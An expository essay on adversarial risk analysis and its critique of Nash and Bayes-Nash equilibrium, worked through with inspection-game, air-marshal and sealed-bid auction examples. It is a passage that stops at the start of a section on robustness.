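# David Ríos Insua's adversarial risk analysis and classical game theory: the critique, the objections and the replies

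## What a Nash equilibrium asks a defender to know

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a method for advising one party in a conflict. The analyst builds a probability model of how the opponent will decide, then recommends the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the values the party attaches to the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Proponents offer ARA as an alternative to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and have applied it to counterterrorism, piracy, cybersecurity and auctions.

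Adversarial risk analysis comes from David Ríos Insua of the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, Jesús Ríos of IBM Research and David Banks, a statistician at Duke University. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) described the field as a combination of statistical risk analysis and game theory, took its examples from business and pointed to uses in national defence. Their book of the same name (Banks, Rios and Insua, 2015) developed the framework at length and won the International Society for Bayesian Analysis's De Groot Prize in 2017. Much of their criticism of game theory concerns how much one side has to know about the other before it can work out what the theory recommends.

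### The equilibrium and its inputs

In the security models, a Defender (she) picks one defence d from a list, and an Attacker (he) picks one attack a. In the simplest version, neither sees the other's choice. The attack then succeeds or fails. For every pair (d, a), each side has its own probability that the attack succeeds and its own utilities for what follows. Averaging over success and failure gives each side an expected utility for the pair, U(d, a) for the Defender and V(d, a) for the Attacker.

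A Nash equilibrium is a pair (d₀, a₀) from which neither side gains by changing only its own choice. In symbols, U(d₀, a₀) ≥ U(d, a₀) for every defence d, and V(d₀, a₀) ≥ V(d₀, a) for every attack a. Sometimes no pair of definite choices satisfies these conditions, and the players must randomise.

The second inequality contains V, so the Defender cannot find the equilibrium without knowing the Attacker's utilities and probabilities. The Attacker likewise needs to know the Defender's. Game theorists usually assume that these quantities are common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

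A small example shows how much depends on the assumption. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* (van Binsbergen and Marx, 2007) uses the inspection game, a textbook case in which a firm decides whether to inspect a worker and the worker decides whether to shirk. The firm pays a wage w unless it catches him shirking. Working takes effort, which lowers his payoff by g, and produces output worth v. An inspection costs the firm h. With w = 4, g = 2, h = 1 and v = 10, the payoffs are as follows, with the firm's first in each cell.

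| | Worker shirks | Worker works |
|---|---|---|
| Firm inspects | −1, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Firm does not inspect | −4, 4 | 6, 2 |

No cell is stable. If the worker shirks, the firm wants to inspect; if the firm inspects, the worker wants to work; if he works, the firm would rather save the cost of inspecting; and if it doesn't inspect, he wants to shirk. In equilibrium, each side therefore randomises at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. Shirking earns the worker w if he escapes inspection and nothing if he doesn't, while working always earns him w − g, so he is indifferent when the firm inspects with probability g/w. An inspection costs the firm h and saves it w if the worker is shirking, so the firm is indifferent when he shirks with probability h/w. In this example, the firm inspects half the time, the worker shirks a quarter of the time, and the firm's expected payoff is 3.5.

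The firm's inspection rate depends on the worker's cost of effort, g, and not on the firm's own cost of inspecting. The firm may have only a rough idea of g. Suppose that g is really 3. If the firm inspects half the time, the worker earns 2 by shirking and 1 by working, so he always shirks and the firm gets −2.5. Had the firm known the right figure, it would have inspected three times in four and still expected 3.5, so its mistake about the worker's preferences lowers its expected payoff by 6.

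The same trouble can arise without randomising. Van Binsbergen and Marx also give a game in which one company chooses product design A or B, and a second company sees the choice and answers with C or D. The leader earns 10 from A and C, 20 from A and D, 30 from B and C, and 10 from B and D. After A, the follower earns 10 from C and 20 from D. After B, it earns t from C and 30 − t from D. If t is above 15, the follower will answer B with C, so the leader should choose B and earn 30. If t is below 15, the follower will answer B with D, so the leader should choose A and earn 20. A leader that believes t is 16 when it is 14 chooses B and earns 10, although t does not directly affect its own profit.

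John Harsanyi proposed the standard way of handling such ignorance in 1967. Each player has a type, which represents what that player knows privately, such as how burdensome the worker finds effort. All players share one probability distribution over types, called the common prior, and this distribution is common knowledge. Each player has a plan that names an action for every type that player might be. The two plans form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if neither player, whatever their type, could do better by changing only their own action.

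If the common prior in the firm example gives even odds on g = 2 and g = 3, the firm inspects three times in four in the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. A worker with g = 2 always works, and one with g = 3 shirks half the time. The overall chance of shirking is then one in four, which keeps the firm indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. The firm no longer needs to know g, but a worker with g = 3 now needs to know the odds the firm puts on g = 3. If the firm were certain that g was 3, he would shirk a quarter of the time instead of half. Harsanyi's construction removes the need for shared knowledge of preferences, but it requires shared knowledge of beliefs about preferences.

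### Five complaints, and what a game theorist can answer

The critique is aimed mainly at the common prior. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (2012), Rios and Rios Insua called it unrealistic, above all in counterterrorism, because computing the equilibrium would require the players to disclose their true beliefs about each other, which real adversaries try to conceal. A game theorist can reply that the prior is a modelling device and doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. Some researchers have also built Bayesian games without a common prior, though Joshi, Rios and Rios remark in *Insider threat modeling* (2019) that these methods have not caught on. The reply answers the point about disclosure, but a practical difficulty remains. An analyst can always write down a prior, but if the Attacker holds a different one, the resulting equilibrium may not describe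 what he will do.

People also fail to play equilibria. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) conclude from repeated findings in behavioural economics that game theory predicts real decisions poorly. They also object to its assumption that players have unlimited powers of calculation. Game theorists have responded with models of limited rationality, and Harsanyi (1982) argued in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect full rationality of each other. The complaint also applies to the usual ARA model, in which the Attacker maximises expected utility. Guikema, McLay and Rothschild (2012) list that assumption, along with common knowledge of rationality, among those that fit actual behaviour badly. Rios and Rios Insua defend it by citing research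 that terrorists tend to put limited resources where significant damage is likely, and they also allow other decision rules.

Banks and colleagues also argue that game theory yields pessimistic and expensive advice because it assumes the opponent will do the most damaging thing he can. This is too strong as a claim about equilibrium in general. The worker in the inspection game, for example, pursues his own payoff and works three times in four. The criticism does fit the max-min models that Gerald Brown and others built for protecting infrastructure, which assume that the attacker inflicts the greatest possible loss. Supporters of these models can reply that the extra spending provides a guaranteed limit on the loss.

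Several equilibria may exist, with no clear rule for choosing among them. In the product game, if the two companies move at the same time and t is 20, both (A, D) and (B, C) are equilibria. The payoffs are 20 and 20 in the first, and 30 and 20 in the second. If the leader aims at (B, C) and the follower aims at (A, D), they end up at (B, D), where each gets 10. Game theorists have proposed criteria for selecting one equilibrium. They can also point out that people who deal with each other regularly often settle on one by custom, though a government and a terrorist cell have less custom to rely on.

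The last complaint is that equilibria are hard to compute outside toy problems. Banks and colleagues give the example of a sealed-bid auction between two bidders with different value distributions. Finding the equilibrium requires solving a system of differential equations that has no general solution and on which several numerical methods have failed. Joshi and colleagues compare the number of inputs. For a basic simultaneous game with n players, Bayesian game theory needs n(n − 1) probability distributions and ARA needs n − 1, so four players require twelve and three respectively. The game theorist's answer is that algorithms improve, as they have for this auction. The comparison also makes ARA look simpler than it is, since each of its n − 1 distributions may depend on many others, and Banks and colleagues concede that ARA's mathematics can be about as complex as game theory's.

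They concede that "none of these criticisms is a sockdologer argument" (a sockdologer is a knockout blow), and they credit game theorists with working hard on the deficiencies. They argue for ARA by comparison, saying that an equilibrium is attractive but so is maximising one's own expected utility.

### Advice for one side

The alternative begins from a complaint of another kind. In a talk at Warwick, Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, objected that equilibria offer no partisan advice. An equilibrium treats the players symmetrically, whereas the Defender has hired an analyst to help her alone. ARA drops the symmetry. She knows her own utilities and probabilities, hence U(d, a), and she treats the Attacker's choice as one more uncertain event. Let p(a) be her attack forecast, the probability she gives to each attack. She then chooses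 the defence d that maximises

Σₐ U(d, a) × p(a),

the sum running over all the attacks open to him. The forecast takes the place of the equilibrium condition, and the formula makes no use of common knowledge.

The inspecting firm needs to forecast only the probability q that the worker shirks. With the original payoffs, inspecting is worth 5 − 6q and not inspecting is worth 6 − 10q, so the firm should inspect whenever q exceeds one quarter. The value of g and the worker's opinion of the firm matter only as aids to estimating q. A firm that puts q at 40 per cent inspects every time, because it expects 2.6 from inspecting and 2 from not inspecting.

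Game theorists object that a forecast can defeat itself, as Van Binsbergen and Marx show. If the firm puts the chance of shirking, q, at 40 per cent, it is sure to inspect. A worker who realises this will not shirk, so the forecast was wrong, but the mistake does no harm because the firm gets 5. A firm that puts q at 20 per cent never inspects and expects 4. If the worker realises this, he always shirks and the firm gets −4. Equilibrium analysis excludes such forecasts, whereas ARA relies on the Defender to avoid them by considering what the opponent expects her to do.

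This approach is older than ARA. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) argued that a player should hold subjective probabilities about the others' actions as about anything else. They said that doing so separates how people ought to play from how they do play, a distinction that the search for solution concepts tends to blur. Howard Raiffa took the same asymmetric view in his work on negotiation, basing prescriptive advice for one party on a description of how the others will behave. Harsanyi objected that this approach throws away the information that the players are rational, and Roger Myerson also criticized it. Banks and colleagues claim only that ARA adds a formal method for arriving at the Defender's forecast. They say that Kadane, Larkey and Raiffa had worked in "non-constructive ways", making room for such a forecast without showing how to produce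 it formally.

### Why the attacker is not a hazard

Once the Attacker's choice has become an uncertain event, the Defender's problem looks like ordinary risk analysis. Engineers have long estimated the chance that a valve fails or a river floods, multiplied it by the damage and spent accordingly. Banks, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, considers this method suitable for accident and life insurance, where hazards arise at random, but unsuitable where they come from an intelligent adversary. Chance's *Adversarial Risk Analysis* describes game theorists as planning against Mr Spock, who can calculate almost without limit, and risk analysts as planning against Nature, which has no agenda.

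A fixed probability of attack misleads when the attacker, unlike a flood, can inspect the defences and choose the weak point. Suppose an analyst gives Site 1 a 90 per cent chance of attack and Site 2 the remaining 10, and the Defender sends her guards to Site 1. An attacker who sees the guards goes to Site 2. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, argue that such an estimate can be less accurate than a random guess if the adversary uses it to decide where to strike. They also reject the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, because it omits correlations among the three that can reverse a ranking of targets. Ruggeri and Ríos Insua, in *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis*, recount that a review for the US National Academy of Sciences had found event trees, which assign probabilities to each branch in a chain of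 chance events, inadequate for bioterrorism because they took no account of the adversary's intentions. The reviewers also had doubts about assuming common knowledge.

Ríos Insua and his colleagues cite Brown and Cox in support, but part of Brown and Cox's argument also counts against ARA. Brown and Cox hold that analysts cannot allow for what an attacker knows when he knows more than they do, and that experts often lack the information to produce useful attack probabilities. ARA still requires an attack forecast. Analysts who don't know what the Attacker knows can spread probability widely over what he might believe. This is more honest than giving a single figure, but it does not supply the missing knowledge.

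ARA changes how the Defender reaches the forecast. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema had already proposed that she model the Attacker's decision, using single best estimates of his utilities and probabilities, and then make each attack's probability proportional to its expected utility to him. If two attacks were worth 60 and 40 to him, she would forecast them at 60 and 40 per cent. Rios and Rios Insua reply that an Attacker who maximises expected utility would always choose the attack worth 60. In their view, she is uncertain about the values 60 and 40 themselves. She therefore describes his utilities and probabilities with distributions. A computer draws one set of values from them, finds the attack that would be best for him under those values, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecast probability of an attack is the share of draws in which it comes out best.

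The defender can often judge directly what the attacker wants and how likely he thinks each attack is to succeed. But when the two sides move at the same time, his best attack also depends on which defence he expects, and to put a probability distribution on that, she has to consider how he reasons about her.

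## The air-marshal example and the regress of beliefs

A Defender who asks what the Attacker expects of her can face an endless regress. If he is as clever as she is, his expectation depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Roger Myerson wrote in 1991 that this regress might make the forecasting approach impossible to carry out. In the passage, which David Banks quotes in a talk on ARA, a player tries to predict his opponents and realises that he must first know what an intelligent person would expect him to do, which is "the problem that he started with". Myerson concluded that the player would have to give up forecasting and solve all the players' problems together, as game theory does.

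Harsanyi makes a closely related complaint in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, that the approach discards the players' knowledge of each other's rationality. He did not object to subjective probabilities themselves, but thought game theory should investigate "how to choose these subjective probabilities in a rational manner" (quoted in Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017, *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*). Harsanyi and Myerson both wrote well before ARA appeared and were criticising the older proposal of Kadane, Larkey and Raiffa.

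Kadane and Larkey held that a player has to find out whether the others are rational, just as he has to find out what they want. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, attributes to them the view that players should use all their evidence about how the others behave, and that rational players who do this need not arrive at a Nash equilibrium. Kadane and Larkey also suggested turning to cognitive psychology for theories of how people decide. Their position is a fair answer to Harsanyi, but it helps less with Myerson's problem, because a government facing a new terrorist group has little past behaviour to study and has to reason about what the group expects.

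A player may also learn less from mutual rationality than Harsanyi supposed. In the inspection game, all four combinations of actions are consistent with both sides being rational, both knowing it, and so on. Shirking makes sense if the worker expects no inspection, not inspecting makes sense if the firm expects the worker to work, working makes sense if the worker expects an inspection, and inspecting makes sense if the firm expects shirking. Picking out the equilibrium requires a further assumption. Robert Aumann, who made a criticism similar to Harsanyi's in 1987, added the common prior, the assumption that ARA's developers find least believable. Larrouy and Lecouteux object that the resulting beliefs are of no practical use to a player, because the theorist constructs them from the choices they are meant to explain.

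The 1982 exchange included a reply and a rejoinder, and two more notes followed in 1983. Alvin Roth's *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* reviewed the issues and added some empirical results. Michael Rothkopf's *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* dealt mainly with bidding and proposed a middle course, modeling competitors as guided partly by rational analysis and partly by other things. Neither the exchange nor the later notes gave the Defender a way to stop the regress.

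### Stopping when the information runs out

ARA deals with the regress by following it for as long as the Defender has information about it. Rios and Rios Insua set out the steps for when both sides move at the same time.

The Defender begins with the Attacker's problem. Let r(d) be the probability he gives to her choosing defence d. He will choose the attack a that maximises

Σ_d V(d, a) × r(d).

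She puts a probability distribution on V, his expected utilities, as before. His forecast r is harder to model because he is unsure what she will do, and she is unsure what probabilities he assigns to her choices.

To get at r, she writes down her own problem as he might see it. In his eyes, she will choose the defence d that maximises

Σ_a U₁(d, a) × p₁(a),

where U₁ is what he takes her expected utilities to be, and p₁ is the attack forecast he imagines her making. She puts distributions on these as well and simulates the choice many times. The share of draws in which d comes out best is her estimate of r(d). But p₁ is itself a forecast of an attack, so finding it means going back to his problem at one further remove. Each new level replaces one unknown forecast with a set of utilities, a set of success probabilities and another unknown forecast.

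She stops at the first level where she can no longer describe the utilities and probabilities. There she assigns a distribution directly to the player's choice, using whatever she still knows. If she knows nothing, she uses a noninformative distribution, such as one that treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She then works back up to p(a), the forecast she needs. Finally, she varies the distribution she assigned at the stopping level to see whether the recommended defence changes. If it does, Rios and Rios Insua conclude that she is still missing relevant information and should gather more intelligence or expert judgement.

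This partly answers Harsanyi. Every level above the last contains a player who maximises expected utility and expects the other side to do the same, so the Defender assumes mutual rationality at as many levels as she can describe. She stops Myerson's regress without solving it. Game theory also stops it, as Rios and Rios Insua point out, by assuming that the players' beliefs are common knowledge. ARA at least lets her check whether stopping there matters. If it does and no further intelligence is available, the method gives her no settled recommendation.

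### Stopping at a fixed level

Another way to end the regress is to fix the number of steps in advance. In level-k thinking, a level-0 player does not reason strategically, and a player at any higher level makes the best reply to an opponent one level below. Banks and colleagues contrast this approach with ending the regress when information runs out. They cite experiments that Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson published in 1994 as evidence that people rarely go beyond level 2. Crawford and Iriberri (2007) report that level-k thinking describes behaviour in many experiments and use it to explain why people overbid in some auctions.

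The implications of these results for terrorists are less clear. Crawford and Iriberri's model covers initial responses, meaning how people play before they have had practice, whereas hijackers may plan for months. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller (2015) reviewed behavioural evidence on terrorists and concluded that they are neither fully rational nor irrational. That fits shallow strategic reasoning, but also other limitations, such as misjudging probabilities. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) examines the difference between a player who cannot reason any further and one who could but believes that his opponent won't. The second may start reasoning more deeply once he learns that he has underestimated his opponent.

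Even if the laboratory results carry over, the Defender can use them only to estimate how deeply the Attacker is likely to reason. She has to reason one level deeper than he does, so against a level-2 Attacker she should reason at level 3.

Rothschild, McLay and Guikema (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis with Incomplete Information*, built a version of ARA on level-k thinking. They applied it to a problem in which the attacker may or may not discover the defender's countermeasures before he acts, and they describe the computing and elicitation it needs as modest. They then combined level-k thinking with robust optimisation in *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* (McLay, Rothschild and Guikema, 2012) to handle quantities that an analyst can bound but cannot reasonably give probabilities. Robust optimisation models cautious players who plan against a range of possible values. Rios and Rios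 Insua would instead put a noninformative distribution over such a range.

With a fixed level, the advice can depend heavily on which level the analyst picks. Banks and colleagues let the Defender spread her probability over several kinds of opponent, who may reason to different depths. Rios and Rios Insua do something similar in their first worked example.

### Marshals on every flight

The Defender is the US Department of Homeland Security, which must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over US territory. The Attacker is a terrorist group deciding whether to attempt a hijacking, without knowing what the department has chosen. These are the Defender's own assessments, with utilities on a scale from 0 to 100.

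| | Utility if a hijacking succeeds | Utility if none succeeds | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 0 | 80 | 0.1 |
| No marshals | 10 | 100 | 0.8 |

If the terrorists make an attempt, her expected utility is 72 with marshals (0.9 × 80) and 28 without (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100). If they make no attempt, she gets 80 with marshals and 100 without. Marshals are therefore worth having only if an attempt is likely enough.

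She thinks the threat could come from either of two classes of Attacker. A failed hijacking is worth 0 to both, and she describes everything else with ranges.

| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the Attacker belongs to this class | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value to him of a successful hijacking | 50 to 100, most likely 100 | 0 to 100, most likely 100 |
| Value to him of making no attempt | 0 to 50, most likely 0 | 0 to 100, most likely 0 |
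| His estimate of success against marshals | 0 to 0.5, all values equally likely | 0 to 0.5, most likely 0 |
| His estimate of success without marshals | 0.5 to 1, all values equally likely | 0.5 to 1, most likely 1 |

The Defender must still estimate how likely each class of Attacker thinks it is that marshals will be on board. She believes that a Class I Attacker can analyse her problem. In her view, he puts her utility between 0 and 40 if a hijacking succeeds and between 60 and 100 if it doesn't, whether or not she uses marshals. She believes he also thinks that marshals would reduce the chance of success by some unknown amount. She has no idea what attack forecast he attributes to her, so she stops there and gives that forecast a uniform distribution from 0 to 1.

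The defender simulates her own choice as the attacker sees it, and marshals are the best option in roughly two-thirds of the draws. She treats that figure as uncertain, so she describes his belief about her choice with a distribution centred on it, about as wide as an estimate from ten observations would give.

The Defender cannot say how a Class II Attacker would analyse her problem, but she thinks he expects marshals. She therefore stops one level sooner than she does for the Class I Attacker and directly assigns a distribution, centred on 75 per cent, to his probability that there are marshals. In level-k terms, the Class I Attacker reasons at level 2 and the Class II Attacker at level 1.

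Rios and Rios Insua ran the simulation with 10,000 draws. The Class I Attacker attempted a hijacking in 84 per cent of them and the Class II Attacker in 39 per cent. Weighting these by the probability of each class gives

0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75.

With that forecast, marshals have an expected utility of 74.0, against 45.9 without them, so the department should use marshals.

Oddly, the Defender has no model of how a Class II Attacker reasons, yet her distribution for his belief is as tight as an estimate from a hundred observations, and much tighter than her distribution for a Class I Attacker's belief. The false precision does little harm here. If she spread her probability evenly over everything he might believe, his chance of attacking would rise from 39 to about 52 per cent, but the combined forecast would rise only to 0.78.

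### Does the stopping point matter?

Rios and Rios Insua do not report a sensitivity test for this example, but their inputs are enough to run one. If q is the probability of an attempt, using marshals is worth 80 − 8q and not using them is worth 100 − 72q. Marshals are the better choice when q exceeds 20/64, or 0.3125, and the forecast of 0.75 is well above that.

They prescribe changing the closing distribution as a test. Suppose the Class I Attacker thinks the Defender is certain he will attack. He then considers marshals more likely, and the combined forecast falls to about 0.7. If he thinks she is certain he won't attack, the forecast rises to about 0.8. The Defender should use marshals in either case.

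A harsher test drops her model of the Attackers' reasoning and allows them to believe anything about the marshals. The table gives the probability of an attempt at the two extremes, with the original forecast between them.

| What the Attackers expect | Class I | Class II | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshals for certain | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| What the Defender thinks they expect | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
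| No marshals for certain | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

Further levels of reasoning could change the forecast only by changing how likely the Attackers think marshals are. The forecast therefore stays between 0.52 and 0.95 however many levels the Defender considers. Myerson's regress arises in this problem but does not change the advice, because a Class I Attacker gets so little from doing nothing that he will often attempt a hijacking even if he is sure to meet marshals, and the Defender thinks she is probably facing Class I.

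Against Class II alone, the regress does matter. At the forecast of 0.39, marshals are still the better choice, by 76.9 to 71.9. But if he is more than about 85 per cent sure that there will be marshals, the forecast falls below 0.3125 and she should leave them off.

Fixing the level of reasoning doesn't help here, because the advice reverses every time the analyst adds two levels. If we replace each of the Defender's ranges for the Class II Attacker with its mean, and assume that both sides know all the values, an attempt is worth 11.1 to him against marshals and 55.6 without them. Making no attempt is worth 33.3. If he thinks marshals are 75 per cent likely, an attempt is worth only 22.2, so he doesn't make one. A Defender who reasons one level beyond him leaves the marshals off. An Attacker one level beyond her attempts a hijacking, and a Defender one level beyond him puts the marshals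 back.

Game theory avoids this alternation. If the same mean values are common knowledge, the only Nash equilibrium has the Defender using marshals half the time and the Attacker attempting a hijacking with probability 0.3125. The Defender's expected utility is then 77.5. ARA, which keeps the uncertainty about the Attacker's values, recommends always using marshals. If he anticipates this and has the mean values, he does not attack and she gets 80. If he attacks anyway, she gets 72. Using marshals half the time would give her 90 if he did not attack but only 50 if he did, so neither policy is better in every case.

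The disagreement disappears once Class I is included again. At his mean values, a Class I Attacker gets 20.8 from an attempt against marshals and 16.7 from doing nothing, so he attacks whatever the Defender does. Because she gives Class I a probability of 0.8, in equilibrium she always uses marshals and a Class II Attacker does nothing. Game theory with rough averages therefore gives the same recommendation as ARA, with an attack probability of 0.8 instead of 0.75. The example shows that ARA can reach a recommendation without common knowledge, but not that the recommendation is better than game theory's.

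The result also depends on the Defender's utilities. Suppose that marshals are more expensive, so that her utility when she uses them and no hijacking succeeds is 60 instead of 80. Marshals are then better only if the probability of an attempt exceeds about 0.61. They are still better at her forecast of 0.75 and at every forecast she can reach by changing the closing distribution, since these run only from about 0.7 to 0.8, so the advice passes the prescribed test. Yet if both classes were more than about 91 per cent sure of meeting marshals, the forecast would drop below 0.61 and she would do better without them. Her own assessment of how the Attackers see her rules this out, but a test of the last level alone does not examine that assessment.

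## The auction example and the burden of eliciting beliefs

In the air-marshal problem, the Defender had to put a range on everything she did not know about her Attacker. A sealed-bid auction, with only two bidders and one object, shows how much the advice can depend on such ranges. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, in *One-Sided Decision Support for Competitive Bidding*, advise Daphne, who is bidding against Apollo. The higher bid wins, and the winner pays what he or she bid. The object is worth 100 to Daphne, so a bid of d gives her an expected utility of

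(100 − d) × P(Apollo bids less than d).

### What Daphne has to supply

To estimate that probability, Daphne works out what Apollo would bid. If the object is worth v to him, he chooses the bid a that maximises (v − a) times his probability of winning with it. She therefore has to estimate his forecast of her bid, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to bid, and so on in a regress.

Rios and colleagues stop at this level because most people would struggle to interpret the quantities at deeper levels. They instead use a rule of thumb in which Apollo expects Daphne to bid the smaller of two amounts. One is a share α of what he thinks the object is worth to her, which leaves her a profit. The other is a share β of what he thinks she believes it is worth to him, which is her guess at his bid. She would not want to pay more than she needs to beat him.

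Daphne has to supply all of the following.

| Quantity | Daphne's judgement |
|---|---|
| Value of the object to her | 100 |
| Its value to Apollo | 60 to 90, most likely 80 |
| What Apollo thinks it is worth to her | 95 to 105 more than it is worth to him |
| What Apollo thinks she believes it is worth to him | 45 to 55 less than it is worth to him |
| The share α | 65 to 75 per cent |
| The share β | 65 to 75 per cent |
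| Spread of Apollo's forecast around the rule of thumb | Standard deviation of 1 |

For every quantity except Apollo's own value, she treats all the numbers in the range as equally likely. She also has to accept that both bidders care only about expected profit and that the rule of thumb describes how Apollo thinks.

Suppose the object is worth 80 to Apollo. On Daphne's middle estimates, he thinks it is worth 180 to her but that she believes it is worth only 30 to him. He expects her to bid 70 per cent of 30, or 21, and bids about 23.5 to be fairly sure of beating her. Rios and colleagues simulated 1,000 such cases and found that Daphne should bid 30.6. Her expected utility is 68.5, so she expects to win about 99 times in 100.

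### How far the bid depends on her judgements

Two of the entries, α and Apollo's opinion of Daphne's value, do not affect the advice. The amount based on Daphne's value is always above 100 and the amount based on Apollo's is never above 34, so the second is always smaller.

The result depends heavily on what Apollo thinks Daphne believes about his value. If he thinks she underestimates it by about 20 instead of 50, his bids rise by about 21, and a bid of 30.6 wins roughly once in a hundred auctions. The advice to Daphne therefore rests on her belief about what Apollo thinks she believes about his value, which she had probably never considered before the analyst asked.

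Rios and colleagues also consider the case where Daphne cannot say what Apollo expects or does not trust the rule of thumb. They then give his forecast of her bid a noninformative distribution, in which every bid from 0 up to his estimate of her value is about equally likely. His chance of winning is now proportional to his bid, so he bids half of what the object is worth to him, between 30 and 45. Daphne's best bid rises to 44.3 and her expected utility falls to 55.3.

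| | Expected utility if the rule of thumb is right | Expected utility if the noninformative model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Daphne bids 30.6 | 68.5 | 0.2 |
| Daphne bids 44.3 | 55.7 | 55.3 |

The two possible mistakes have very different costs. If she bids 44.3 when the rule of thumb is right, she gives up 12.8. If she bids 30.6 when the noninformative model is right, she wins about one auction in 400 and so gives up almost everything.

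Critics can object that ARA requires more judgements than anyone can make with confidence, and that its advice is no better than those judgements. Wang (2011), in *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis*, a master's thesis that Banks supervised, concedes that decision analysis "suffers the usual criticism of Bayesian subjectivity". Finding an equilibrium also requires judgements, such as how much each bidder might value the object. But ARA's developers criticise game theory for assuming knowledge that nobody has, so critics can fairly ask whether Daphne has the knowledge that ARA requires of her.

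### What each model of the opponent requires

Banks and colleagues describe ARA as a way for an analyst to express her beliefs about an opponent's utilities, capabilities, probabilities and type of strategic calculation. *Auctions* (2015), a chapter of the book by Banks, Ríos and Ríos Insua, gives the example of Bonnie bidding against Clyde for a rare book. What she has to assess depends on how she thinks he chooses his bid.

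| How Clyde chooses his bid | What Bonnie must assess |
|---|---|
| He bids a share of what the book is worth to him | Its value to him, and the share |
| He forecasts Bonnie's bid, assuming that she bids a share of her value | Its value to him, what he thinks it is worth to her, and the share he thinks she bids |
| He forecasts Bonnie's bid, assuming that she forecasts his | Its value to him, what he thinks it is worth to her, and what he thinks she expects him to bid |
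| He solves for an equilibrium | Its value to him, and what he thinks it is worth to her |

Each entry in the right-hand column is a whole probability distribution. The chapter calls the difficulty of eliciting these distributions "fundamental", because "people do not think clearly enough to have fully coherent Bayesian beliefs", and describes research on elicitation as discouraging. Experts are overconfident, contradict themselves and answer differently when the wording changes. The chapter replies that small errors often leave the solution unchanged and that sensitivity analysis can find the cases where they don't.

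One of its own examples supports both parts of the reply. The book is worth $150 to Bonnie. She thinks it could be worth anywhere from nothing to $200 to Clyde, and that he bids about 90 per cent of its value to him. She should bid about $75. If he bids the full value, or only half of it, she should still bid $75, because in each case her chance of winning rises in proportion to her bid. Her best bid therefore hardly depends on the share he bids, but it does depend on the range of values. If the book is worth between $100 and $200 to him and he bids 90 per cent of that, her best bid is $120.

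### Splitting the forecast into smaller questions

If Daphne refuses to answer these questions, she still has to forecast Apollo's bid. ARA's developers argue that she will forecast it better by answering several simple questions than one hard one. Merrick and Parnell's *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) gives some support for this. They applied event trees, game theory and other methods to the same problem, screening containers for radiological material. They found it hard to judge what an attacker will do, particularly when he adapts to the defences, and concluded that ARA helps to break the judgement into parts.

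Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, set out to measure the benefit of breaking an expert's judgement into parts. Instead of asking the expert how likely an attack is, they ask how much the attacker values doing nothing, on a scale where a failed attack is 0 and a successful one is 1, and how likely he thinks he is to succeed. He attacks if his estimated chance of success exceeds the value of doing nothing. In their illustration, he thinks his chance is between 50 and 100 per cent if the defender does nothing and between 10 and 40 per cent if she defends. They forecast that he attacks with probability 0.92 in the first case and 0.43 in the second.

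They then compared the variance of the two kinds of forecast. For the direct kind, they assumed the expert might give any pair of probabilities in which an attack was at least as likely without a defence as with one, so each probability had a variance of about 0.056. For ARA, they chose similarly vague distributions for the attacker's values and beliefs, ran the simulation 10,000 times with 10,000 draws in each run, and obtained a variance of about 0.000022. They concluded that ARA tends to give more precise estimates.

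The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the smaller variance is only the simulation's sampling error. With those distributions, the exact probability of an attack on an undefended target is two-thirds. An estimate of it from 10,000 draws has a variance of

(2/3 × 1/3) / 10,000 ≈ 0.000022.

A million draws would make the variance a hundred times smaller but would not improve anyone's judgement. A fair test would let the expert's answers about the attacker vary as freely as the direct forecast does.

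Ríos Insua and colleagues promised behavioural experiments to check their claims. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) reports that people's direct forecasts differ from those obtained by recombining their separate answers. This difference doesn't establish which forecasts are more accurate. Three ways of recombining the answers, including ARA's, predicted better than a fourth, so the method of recombination matters. The paper also notes the task's large cognitive burden and suggests alternatives such as role-playing, which earlier studies had found to predict well compared with game theory and unaided judgement.

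Analysts can also make the questions easier, since splitting up a forecast helps only when the parts are easier to judge than the whole. In 2013, Chen Wang and Vicki Bier proposed asking experts only to rank the attacker's options. The analyst then looks for distributions over the attacker's priorities that would produce those rankings. This method would suit a list of terrorist targets better than Daphne's auction, where her hardest question is what Apollo thinks she believes.

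### Testing a range of beliefs

Another reply is to accept that the judgements are rough and check whether reasonable changes to them would alter the advice. *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis*, by Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues, illustrates this with an organisation planning a trip. The organisation can take a safe but costly route, or a cheaper, more dangerous one with or without protection. An attacker sees its choice before deciding whether to strike.

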